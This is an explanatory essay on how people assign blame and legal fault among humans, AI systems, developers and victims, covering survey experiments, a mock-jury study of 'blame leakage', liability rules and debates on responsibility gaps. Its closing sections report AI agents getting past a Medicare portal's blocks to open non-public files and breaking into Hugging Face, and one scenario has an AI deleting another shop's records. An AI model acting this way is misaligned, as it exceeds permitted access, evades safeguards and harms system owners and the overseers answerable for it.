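The user's share falls from 40% to 16%, but much of that drop occurs because the list contains another party. If people had kept the user's rating at 49.7, the total would be 49.7 + 69.9 + 79.3 = 198.9, and the user's share would still fall to 25%. Only the remaining drop, from 25% to 16%, reflects a change in how people judged the user. The language model's share is also much smaller than the undivided AI's (39% against 60%), although its rating is nearly as high.

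A survey that asks people to divide blame into shares can make users look less culpable by listing more machine parts. Shares also hide how much blame there is. Someone who gives the user and the AI 10 points each thinks neither did much wrong, and someone who gives them 90 each thinks both behaved terribly, but both respondents would report a 50–50 split. In Awad and colleagues' stories, a fully automated car would always get 100% if it were the only party listed, so its share would have to fall if a human were added and given any blame. Awad and colleagues used separate ratings, so the drop they found reflects participants' judgments. The trade-off that Meier and colleagues found is likewise informative only if participants were free to blame both agents heavily.

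Separate ratings also have a weakness, because people may use the scales differently for a human and a machine. A rating of 50 points might then express milder blame for a car than for its driver. Asking people to divide a total makes them compare the two directly, which is useful when somebody has to pay a fixed sum, such as the cost of repairs. The conversion in the table also only approximates the shares participants would give if a survey asked for them, since some might assign all the blame to the worst offender.

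### Assistants and advisors

Many AI systems only warn or advise a person, who then acts. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested whether people blame only the human in such cases, as they might with a smoke alarm. The study used 746 people and stories about a driver whose car has an AI that warns of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The AI was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or did not. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the driver and the AI were each responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

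When the car crashed, people rated an active AI 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the AI was active. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI. When the crash was avoided, people rated the active AI about as responsible as the driver. The AI's rating was 86 points higher than after a crash, a very large difference (*d* = 1.64), while the driver's was about the same either way. Whether the AI spoke or vibrated made no difference.

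Longin and colleagues call this an outcome bias, but it may be partly reasonable. If a driver avoids a crash after the assistant's warning, the warning probably helped, but if the driver crashes anyway, the assistant may have done all it could. The ratings were also of "responsibility", an ambiguous word, so a high rating after a safe journey is not necessarily moral praise.

Participants strongly agreed that the AI was a tool, yet they held it partly responsible. To see whether people would do the same for any tool, the researchers gave 194 others the crash stories without the word "AI". This group did not rate the warning system as more responsible when it was active, so the label seems to matter. The effect on the driver is less clear. The driver's rating fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was active. The researchers' main statistical model did not count this drop as reliable,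 although the plausible range for it (about 6 to 29 points) excludes zero. More than half of the drop in the driver's rating with the AI might therefore have come from having any warning system at all.

*The Power of Advice* (Hanson, Starr and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 555 people blamed human and robot advisors for recommending a moral choice about as much as they would have blamed them for making it themselves. A second experiment, with 1,326 people, added a human or robot who received the advice and made the decision. The result for advisors was the same, and people blamed deciders more when they ignored advice, especially when a robot ignored a human.

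An advisor and a decider can thus each receive roughly as much blame as a lone decider would, so people are not dividing a fixed total. The driver in Longin and colleagues' stories did lose some responsibility to the AI, but that AI only warned of danger and left the choice to the driver, whereas an advisor that recommends sacrificing somebody tells the decider what to choose.

Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) found that people judged both human and robot advisors more positively when their advice favoured the common good over one person's life. Such advice may still attract more blame, as sacrificing the miner did in the mine-train experiments.

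The penalty for ignoring advice gives people a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong. If Martin's nurse expects criticism for overruling an AI that recommends cancelling his visits, she may accept the recommendation. Awad and colleagues describe a similar suspicion that some judges deciding on pretrial release rely too heavily on risk scores because doing so reduces their own responsibility if a released defendant commits a crime. They also imagine drivers who learn not to correct a car's mistakes so that the car will be blamed for a crash.

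## Blame for designers, and legal fault when the machine cannot be sued

Engineers decide how a machine will behave, and a company decides to sell or use it. Hidalgo's book *How Humans Judge Machines* concludes that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command, which would place it on the engineers and the company. A court can also make them pay damages, which it cannot do with a machine.

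In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Gabriel Lima and his colleagues report three studies with 1,153 people about harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants blamed both developers and users heavily. Giving a simple explanation of the AI's decision did not change how much participants blamed anyone, although some scholars had hoped that such explanations would make it easier to hold the humans behind these systems responsible. When the explanation showed that the system had based its decision on gender or race, participants blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more.

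Perceived unfairness mainly raised blame for developers, while perceived harm mainly raised blame for users. Blame for the AI depended on whether participants thought it was appropriate to blame an AI at all. Those who thought so blamed it as much as they blamed the humans. This last finding is a correlation, which the researchers drew partly from participants' typed reasons after failing to vary how autonomous the AI seemed.

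### Judging the engineers instead of the robot

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) added the repair robot's builders to the usual mine-train story. In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 American adults, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity, and gave each person one of four versions. In three of them, participants judged a repairman, a repair robot, or a repair robot described as programmed by the company's engineers. In the fourth, they read about the programmed robot but judged the engineers. Everyone answered yes or no on whether switching the train towards the one miner (or programming the robot to do so) was permissible, and whether the agent should do it.

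| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the plain robot about equally, in line with the later mine-train studies. The second and third rows describe the same robot, and anyone who thinks about it knows that robots are programmed, yet mentioning the engineers lowered approval by 9 to 10 points. Chen and Xie call this the programmer visibility effect. About two thirds of participants still wanted the train switched when the engineers were mentioned.

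Chen and Xie take the result as a problem for value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They distinguish three sets of norms that alignment could target: how a human should act in a situation, how a machine should act in it, and how a designer should program a machine to act in it. In Martin's case, his sister might think that a human carer or a robot should tell the nurse about the tablets, but still object to a manufacturer programming every robot it sells to break promises when health is at stake. If the manufacturer had asked her only what a robot should do, it would have built one that she disliked once she learned it had been programmed to behave that way.

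They offer two explanations for the effect. One is that programming the choice turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. A repairman at the switch decides once, in a hurry, while engineers decide for every future train and have time to think of something better. The other is that people object to letting a machine make such a decision at all, whatever the engineers program it to choose. Both explanations could apply to the same person.

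Participants' typed reasons only partly support the second explanation. Objections to a robot making life-and-death decisions appeared in 7.6% of answers about the plain robot and 12.4% of those about the programmed one. But they appeared in only 5.6% of answers about the engineers, where support for switching the train was lowest, so they can't explain much of that drop. Reasons based on duties or rules rose from 17.3% for the plain robot to 26.7% for the engineers, as one would expect if people dislike the policy. A language model sorted the answers, and Chen and Xie treat this analysis as exploratory.

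A company manual that tells human repairmen to switch the train in such cases could help separate the two explanations. The manual would set a standing policy without any machine, so approval should fall if the policy troubles people and stay the same if they object only to delegating the decision to a machine.

The effect is less secure than the table makes it look. The four versions differed reliably overall (*p* = .034 for permissibility and .006 for what the agent should do), but several of the individual comparisons are borderline. On permissibility, the engineers were 8.1 points below the robot (*p* = .053) and 8.2 points below the repairman (*p* = .050). On what the agent should do, neither the programmed robot (*p* = .233) nor the engineers (*p* = .058) differed reliably from the repairman. Chen and Xie report ten such comparisons, and with that many, some may look significant by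 chance. Under a strict correction, which divides the .05 threshold by ten, only one gap remains significant, the 13.4 points between the plain robot and the engineers on what the agent should do. Part of that gap comes from the plain robot's high figure.

The experiment also did not measure blame, and people can answer even closely related questions differently. Of the 333 participants who thought it impermissible to switch the train, 89 still thought the agent should do it. The path model predicts that engineers who program the sacrifice will get more blame than a repairman who makes it, because more people think the engineers are breaking a norm and the engineers cannot plead panic. That prediction is untested, and one older result counts somewhat against it. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Shank and DeSanti (2018), based on publicised AI failures, in which describing the failure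 as a moral violation led people to see more wrongness in the AI but not in its organisation, programmers or users.

Chen and Xie did not say whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on data. A written rule looks more deliberate, so people may judge it more strictly than behaviour that no single engineer chose. If so, the effect could be weaker for AI systems trained on data, which now raise most of these questions.

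### Who people expect to pay

A person may want a company to pay for harm that it did little to cause, since the company profits from the product and can insure itself. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm* (2023), Lima and others therefore asked 572 people about legal damages instead of blame. Participants judged how much users and developers should pay in 37 scenarios from Hidalgo's book. They held both legally responsible and expected developers to pay more than users. The sums varied widely between scenarios and depended, among other things, on how wrong the act seemed and whether it had a victim. *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), a handbook chapter, reports that people expected developers to bear the largest share in most cases.

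The machine itself could also pay. A 2017 proposal in the European Union would have given autonomous robots a form of legal personhood, so that they could pay for the damage they caused. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* tested this idea on 3,315 Americans, who read about harm in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, their wish to punish an AI or robot averaged 1.42, compared with 2.41 for a human. But they opposed letting it own assets (−0.96 on a scale from −2 to 2), which it would need to compensate anyone, and they doubted that punishment would deter it or serve as retribution. They also held others, such as the manufacturer, responsible.

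A victim who won a lawsuit against a robot with no assets would get nothing. Critics cited by Lima and colleagues also fear that letting people sue robots would shield the humans behind them from liability they deserve.

### The verdict without the AI

Under current law, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued, be legally at fault or pay compensation. A court has to trace the harm to a person or a company. Diamantis (2020) points out in *Who Pays for AI Injury* that this often works badly. Algorithms are not people, and many of the most important ones are not products, so the harms they cause do not always fit existing kinds of liability, and a victim may be left without a remedy. He proposes modestly extending the principles that make corporations liable.

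Jurors may think that the AI is at fault, even though no verdict form lists it. Nguyen and colleagues studied where that blame goes. They call the part that falls on the victim or the user, instead of the company that deployed the AI, "blame leakage". In their preregistered experiment, 199 American participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, acted as jurors in two of four invented lawsuits. In each lawsuit, somebody had accidentally lost $100,000 in an incident involving a generative AI system.

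In one case, an author emails his unpublished novel to a few friends. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI for feedback instead of reading it. The company behind the AI trains it on uploads unless users opt out. Strangers later get the AI to reproduce long excerpts, and the publisher cancels the author's $100,000 contract. In another case, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and it deletes the records of a shop that shares his server.

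The researchers first taught participants what counts as legal fault. An action had to be careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and a reasonable observer could have foreseen harm of that kind. Participants then gave their verdicts in three phases:

1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI.
2. They learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault, and divided 100% among the other three.
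3. They learned the rules that turn fault into money, and divided it again while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. The AI received some fault in 97 of 389 verdicts. Participants blamed it more often in the cases about the manuscript (40%) and the deleted records (37%), where the company had contributed to the harm, than in the other two (16% and 10%), where it had not. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted records because it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35% but remarked that it could only delete what the company's settings allowed.

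The experiment also tested the path model by asking participants what each party had caused, should have prevented and could have prevented. In the second phase, among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, the one with more of these grounds for blame received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% expected by chance. The model was much worse at predicting equal fault. Two parties with the same answers received shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% expected by chance.

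### Two ways to count leaked blame

Three participants gave identical first verdicts on the leaked novel. Each assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Once the AI was off the list, they divided the fault like this:

| Participant | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
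| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant transferred all of the AI's fault to the company, so no blame leaked. The third leaked blame by any measure, because the company ended up with less than it had before. The second is harder to classify. This participant kept the company, author and editor in their old proportions and scaled their shares up to total 100% (40 / 85, for example, is 47%). The author and editor together gained 8 points, but the participant still blamed them in the same proportion to the company.

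If the company should answer for everything its AI does, those 8 points leaked. By this absolute count, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). If scaling up is the neutral result, the second participant's verdict shows no leakage, and leakage occurred in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). This second count excludes two verdicts that had given the AI all the fault and so could not be scaled. The two rates differ because they use different baselines, not because of uncertainty about what participants did.

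American courts have used both calculations, in different situations. When an employee causes harm, the employer generally takes over the employee's share. In a 2021 Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two. When a defendant is bankrupt, courts and statutes mostly scale up the remaining shares in proportion. In a 1983 California case, shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. An AI is more like the employee than an unrelated bankrupt defendant, because the company built or chose it and controls how it works. That favours the higher figure, though less clearly when a user has given the AI access to somebody else's files.

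Both percentages cover only verdicts that blamed the AI. Of all 389 verdicts, about 18% showed leakage by the absolute count and 7% by the proportional one. By the absolute count, the blame went only to the user in 31 verdicts, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants their earlier answers and ignored very small changes, but no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. Some of the shifts may therefore be second thoughts unrelated to removing the AI.

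### What leaked blame costs a victim

The cost of leaked blame depends on two legal rules that vary among American states. The first applies when the victim is partly at fault. Under comparative negligence, a victim with 10% of the fault loses 10% of the compensation, while under contributory negligence a victim with any fault gets nothing. The second applies when one defendant cannot pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything owed from any defendant at fault, though some states apply this only to a defendant with more than half of the fault.

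If the editor has no money, the author would receive the following sums out of his $100,000 when the rules are applied to the three verdicts.

| Rule | First verdict | Second verdict | Third verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability from 51% of the fault | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
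| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under proportionate liability, the author collects $25,000 less in the third verdict than in the first, because he cannot collect the shares of damages that shifted to him or to the penniless editor. With a 51% threshold for joint and several liability, the eight-point shift in the second verdict puts the company below the threshold, and the author loses $43,000. Full joint and several liability protects him when blame shifts to the editor but not when it shifts to him, so he still loses $15,000 in the third verdict. Under contributory negligence he collects nothing in any of the three, since he was 10% at fault from the start. Under that rule, a victim whom the jury first thought blameless would lose the whole $100,000 if a single point of blame shifted to him.

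Participants in the third phase rarely bent their findings to help a victim, though jurors who understand such rules might. In the groups that learned a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%) crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who hadn't learned the rule. No single rule had a reliable effect, but the four pooled together increased verdicts on the side that favours victims by 3.9 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6.

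Participants who did cross a threshold either gave no reason or wrote about the facts of the case. One had put the author's fault at 20%, but after learning that any fault would leave the author with nothing, reduced it to zero, saying the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do. This may have been a sincere change of mind. Another reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his compensation, and repeated the reasons given earlier for the 50%. Both gave reasonable justifications for a verdict without mentioning compensation.

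### Colorado, the European Union and a proposed exception

Few laws deal directly with fault for harm caused by AI. In May 2026 Colorado passed a statute to replace its earlier AI Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new statute applies to lawsuits under the state's antidiscrimination law about consequential decisions that an automated system materially influenced, and it divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A court could not assign part of the fault to the software. The author of the leaked novel could not use this provision, because nobody discriminated against him. If each company has to pay only its own share, the victim bears the risk that one of them has gone bankrupt.

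The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, is broader. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes companies strictly liable for defective products, so a victim does not have to prove negligence. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. The directive covers products released from 9 December 2026. Each member state has to put it into national law, so a victim's position also depends on how and when her country does so.

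Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower rule for the United States, where no state has enacted strict liability for AI products. Companies that deploy generative AI carelessly and people who use it carelessly would be jointly and severally liable for the harm they cause together. Nevada and Oregon already have similar exceptions. They normally make each defendant pay only its own share, but keep joint liability for certain harms from hazardous substances. The proposed exception would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay. It would not help in the 23 verdicts in which blame shifted only to the victim.

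Under joint liability, a company with 1% of the fault might have to pay for nearly all the harm a careless user caused. The researchers accept that this could burden small firms and slow innovation, but they think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it. They also argue that jurors would be unlikely to assign fault to an innocent company just to get a victim paid. In the two cases that tested joint liability, participants cleared the company completely in 58 verdicts before they learned the rule, and afterward they assigned it some fault in only two of those.

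That reassurance is limited because the experiment did not reveal who could afford to pay. A juror in a real trial can guess that an AI company has more money than an editor. The participants also decided alone, without lawyers pressing them to find a little fault in the richer defendant. Valerie Hans's research on real juries, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, is somewhat reassuring because it found no support for the simple idea that jurors rule against companies because they are rich. But the jurors she studied held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, and were more suspicious of the people who had been injured.

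## Whether machines should be held to different standards

Researchers who find that people blame machines and humans differently often treat the difference as a mistake. But people also expect more of a surgeon than of a passer-by who gives first aid, and nobody's accountability suffers. Anyone who thinks that a different standard for machines does harm needs an argument along these lines:

1. People judge machines by a different standard from humans.
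2. No relevant difference between machines and humans warrants this.
3. The blame that people place on a machine, or withhold from it, changes what they demand of the humans behind it.
4. So accountability and oversight suffer.

The conclusion needs some support of its own, because a change in what people demand of humans could also be an improvement.

### The same conduct, judged differently

"Standard" can mean a norm or how severely people enforce it. The evidence that severity differs is good. People blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice the miner, and a human more than an AI for hacking bank accounts. The evidence that norms differ is thinner. Chen and Xie cite Kneer and Viehoff (2025), who found that people more often say that an AI should put fairness above total benefit when dividing something scarce than that a human should. Chen and Xie also report that in means-end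 dilemmas, Chu and Liu found that more people thought a robot should make the sacrifice than thought a human should.

An opponent can reply that people may be applying the same standard but assuming different facts about machines and humans, as when Martin's sister assumes that the robot had a record of his pulse and a human carer did not.

This reply works only if her assumption is true. If the robot had no pulse sensor, she is judging it for a fault it did not commit, and applying the right standard to the wrong facts does not help the robot's maker. So the premise holds in a modest form, that people often judge the same described conduct differently when a machine does it. But machines get more blame than humans for some choices and less for others, so an argument that different standards weaken accountability has to be made separately for each kind of case.

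### Differences that might warrant it

A carer decides about one patient, while a program's choice is closer to a policy that every copy repeats. Suppose that 10,000 patients each have one night a year like Martin's. If human carers misjudge 3% of those nights, they make 300 mistakes for all sorts of reasons. If a program misjudges 1%, it makes 100, but they may all involve patients whose medication keeps their pulse too slow to set off the alarm. If so, the program will fail those patients every time until somebody changes it. So it is reasonable to ask the manufacturer to test the program on such patients before selling it, which nobody could ask of a carer on his first night.

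Humans also follow policies, and a hospital protocol that told every carer to ignore a slow pulse would fail the same patients as a robot with that rule. Because a policy can affect many people, it warrants a stricter standard whether humans or machines carry it out. The programmer visibility effect suggests that people may already be stricter when they notice that somebody has set a policy. This standard would apply to nearly all machines but only some human choices. It also concerns what to demand of the policy's maker beforehand, and gives no obvious reason to blame an individual robot more for a single failure.

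A person who freezes at the railway switch out of fear or grief has an excuse that a robot lacks. Excusing only the person applies the same standard to both, since a person who felt neither emotion would not deserve the excuse. But machines face difficulties too, such as a noisy sensor or an ambiguous instruction, and a fair judge would also allow for those. Franklin and colleagues' participants did so to some extent for automated cars in complex traffic.

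**Knowledge.** People blame an agent more for harm it foresaw, and a machine that reads a pulse every second can foresee things that a carer cannot. It may also miss what any carer would notice, such as that the person they look after has stopped making jokes. Greater knowledge therefore justifies judging a machine more strictly only after somebody has checked what information the machine had at the time.

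Punishment can hurt a human and may change how he behaves. A robot cannot suffer punishment, and a manufacturer that corrects a robot is not punishing it. Fines work on corporations, which also feel no pain, because the people who run and own them lose money. A care robot has no money and, as far as anyone knows, nothing else that it minds losing. This difference gives people a good reason to direct their demands at humans, but no reason to demand less.

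The second premise is therefore false as it stands, because at least scale and sanction are relevant. But neither justifies the particular differences that the experiments found, such as a robot getting more blame than a repairman for leaving a switch alone.

### Transparency as a test case

Philosophers have argued the same point about transparency, meaning how much an outsider can learn about how a decision was made. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent humans are. They review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque, and argue that AI is not much worse in some respects and is better in others.

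Some psychological research suggests that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Emma Young (2022) describes, point out that nobody requires judges, recruiters and doctors to explain every decision, while some American states require companies that use algorithms in hiring to explain the steps. They think people object to unexplained algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. If so, part of the demand for transparency rests on that mistaken belief.

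In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates Zerilli and colleagues' argument that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if this is true, it is a mistake to want the AI to be more transparent. Hill accepts the first claim for the sake of argument but disputes the second, arguing that humans and opaque AI differ in a way that matters. For example, nobody can see into a night nurse's mind, but her supervisors know that tired nurses misread labels and skip checks, and they can plan for it. If a program misjudges patients because of a quirk in its training data, nobody may know what kind of mistake to look for, even if the program is at least as transparent as the nurse.

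In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh give two arguments for a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. They limit their conclusion to those situations, so it allows for equal treatment elsewhere.

How hard a standard is to meet also matters. An inspector can rerun a program with one fact changed, but she cannot do that with a human manager. It may be fair to hold the program to a higher standard simply because it can meet one, just as courts expect footage from a shop with security cameras but not from a market stall.

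Requiring more disclosure does not always improve accountability. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, recommends that public agencies explain AI-supported decisions as an official would explain her own, including how to complain. The agency then remains fully responsible for the decision however it was produced, and the applicant can question it in ordinary language. A citizen who received a description of the algorithm instead would know more but might be less able to object. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines other objections to full disclosure, including that applicants could game a published algorithm and that sophisticated algorithms would be hard to understand even if published.

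Much of this dispute disappears if the two sides have different audiences in mind. Martin's sister needs a reason she can contest, and the kind of reason a human manager would give is enough. An inspector responsible for 10,000 patients needs to find a fault that repeats, which requires more from a program than from a manager. The inspector can also check, on the sister's behalf, that the program's stated reason reflects how it made the decision.

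### The responsibility gap

The third premise connects the machine to the humans behind it, and one version concerns what those humans deserve. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the maker or the operator answers for what a machine does, because one of them controls it. But a machine that keeps learning may do things neither could have predicted. If people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, nobody is responsible for those things.

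Robert Sparrow applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asks who could be blamed if such a weapon deliberately killed soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers are poor candidates for blame if the weapon really makes its own choices, particularly if they warned the army that it might choose badly. The commanding officer did not choose the target, and the weapon cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks that wars can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for such deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

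The argument depends heavily on how much foresight responsibility requires. The programmers did not foresee this killing, but they may well have foreseen that the weapon would sometimes kill people it shouldn't. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, and nobody excuses him for that. Matthias could reply that the dog's owner knows what dogs do, while a learning machine may do something of a kind that nobody has seen before. That reply seems right the first time such a thing happens, but less convincing after it has happened several times.

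In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as several distinct practices, including asking someone to explain a decision, judging his character by it, and imposing a penalty. One of these may make sense where another does not. A hospital director who could not have foreseen a robot's mistake may not deserve punishment, but she can still be asked why the hospital bought the robot and what she will change.

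In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who worry about such gaps to say more exactly when they occur and, if they do, why they are bad. The second question is harder than it looks, because when someone dies in an accident that was nobody's fault, people regret the death but do not usually think the lack of a culprit is an additional harm. A state can also make a company pay for harm without showing that it deserved blame, as the European Union's directive on defective products does.

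John Danaher has written on both sides of this question. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) he argues that people want a culprit punished when somebody is wronged, and that robots will cause harms for which there is no suitable culprit. Compensation does not fill this gap, because money meets the need for repair but not the wish for retribution. He warns that people may pick a scapegoat. Participants in the earlier survey did want to punish AI and robots somewhat, which fits his claim that people want a culprit punished.

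Danaher's later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), focuses on moral dilemmas. When every option violates some norm, the person who chooses bears a burden even if she chooses as well as anyone could. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may be troubled by the decision for years. Danaher suggests that letting a machine decide can sometimes spare people this burden, so a responsibility gap may be welcome.

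The difficulty with Danaher's suggestion is that someone still makes the tragic choice. In the simplified planner for Martin's robot, whoever set the weights made it in advance for every patient, probably without feeling very much. The suggestion is more attractive if a public body sets the weights openly and spares the doctor at the bedside from making the choice than if a supplier sets them without telling anyone.

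### Where the blame goes

The other version of the third premise is about whom people actually blame, regardless of who deserves it. Blame could go wrong in two ways. Suppose the care agency's program cancels Martin's night visits and he comes to harm. His sister may blame the program and so demand less of the agency. Or she may decide that a program cannot be blamed, and blame the agency, the nurse who signed the schedule, or nobody.

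Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes people in the nurse's position. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argues that the nearest human operator can protect the reputation of a highly automated system by taking the blame. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots made mistakes, but years of automation had also left them with little practice in handling such a situation. Nguyen and colleagues relate their idea of blame leakage to Elish's.

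*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, offers evidence that people ask less of a company when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. In eight studies, participants read about gender discrimination in hiring by a human or an algorithm. When the algorithm discriminated, they were less outraged and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The main reason was that they thought the algorithm was not motivated by prejudice. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than their staff, reduced inequality.

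An algorithm presumably does not despise women, and contempt is part of what makes a sexist recruiter outrageous, so people's lower outrage at the algorithm's motives seems warranted. But the woman who did not get the job has lost as much in either case, and the company chose the algorithm, could have tested it, and gained from using it. The lower demands people place on the company therefore seem unwarranted.

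*Blaming Humans and Machines* found that people blamed developers and users more when an AI's decision was based on gender or race. This is compatible with Bigman and colleagues' result, because that study compared a biased AI with one whose bias was not apparent, while Bigman and colleagues compared an AI that discriminates with a human who does. People may object strongly to a biased algorithm and still object less than they would to a biased recruiter.

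The strongest objection to the premise is that blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another. In the studies of moral advice, blaming the advisor did not reduce blame for the decider. Other studies did find a trade-off, especially when a human and a machine shared one task. The premise is therefore plausible for particular arrangements, such as a driver supervising a car, but doubtful as a general rule.

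### From blame to oversight

Holding machines to lower standards can weaken oversight by reducing the financial incentive for it. Suppose an audit of hiring software costs a company $40,000 and would prevent a scandal expected to cost $50,000. The audit is worth buying. If people are more forgiving because an algorithm made the decisions, and the scandal would cost only $30,000, the company saves $10,000 by skipping the audit, and could do so without anyone there intending harm.

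Companies may also encourage people to see the machine as the culprit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An expert quoted by the science news site Scimex (2026) warned afterward that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility away from the institutions behind it. GovTech reports similar warnings that attributing too much to AI could give companies a loophole, and quotes ethicists who pointed out that the same intrusion by a human would have been a crime.

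However, good oversight often needs less blame. Air accident investigators look for causes without assigning guilt, partly because pilots who expect punishment hide their mistakes. If a hospital punished somebody for every bad decision a robot made, staff might soon stop reporting most of them. If accountability means finding and correcting faults, less blame could help.

But air accident investigators can demand records because a legislature gave them that power, and politicians are more likely to grant such powers when the public is angry. Low blame where reporting is compulsory is quite different from low blame where it isn't, and most uses of AI have had nothing like these investigators.

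### The Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 allows a rough test of the argument outside the laboratory. OpenAI assigned an agent to find out how much Australia spends on medicines. A statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked the agent's requests, but the agent gained access and opened non-public files. According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), the portal was separate from patients' records, and the government found no evidence that the agent had seen any of them.

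The agent could have reported that the figures were unavailable without violating any norm, so it did not face a moral dilemma. No one seems to have measured how the public divided the blame. The closest figures come from an August survey, taken before the public knew of the breach and reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In it, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but these figures do not show who they would blame. The evidence is therefore about what politicians, journalists and experts demanded, and of whom.

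| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing its agents' past activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |
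| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | 110 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 145 |

Everyone who had to answer for the breach was human. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the hearing, so the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner, but had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts.

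Officials also came under scrutiny. On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages at a senator's request. Drawing on these documents, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's email went unread for about 36 hours and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

The case counts against the claim that treating a machine as an agent excuses its makers. Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as if it were a person, but he still directed his complaints at OpenAI. *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Irish Times, objected to such language anyway, and argued that one might as well blame a bullet for a shooting. Others objected to an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that its models took "actions we did not intend". As the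 path model would predict, critics responded by asking whether the company should and could have prevented the harm. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that the hack could easily have been stopped, for instance by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet.

The most specific admission in Kwon's apology, though, was of an ordinary human failing. Employees knew what had happened and decided to wait, and 30 days passed between discovery and notice. He described the breach itself as accidental. He promised closer monitoring of new models in training, but he also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, which shifts a little of the burden to the victim.

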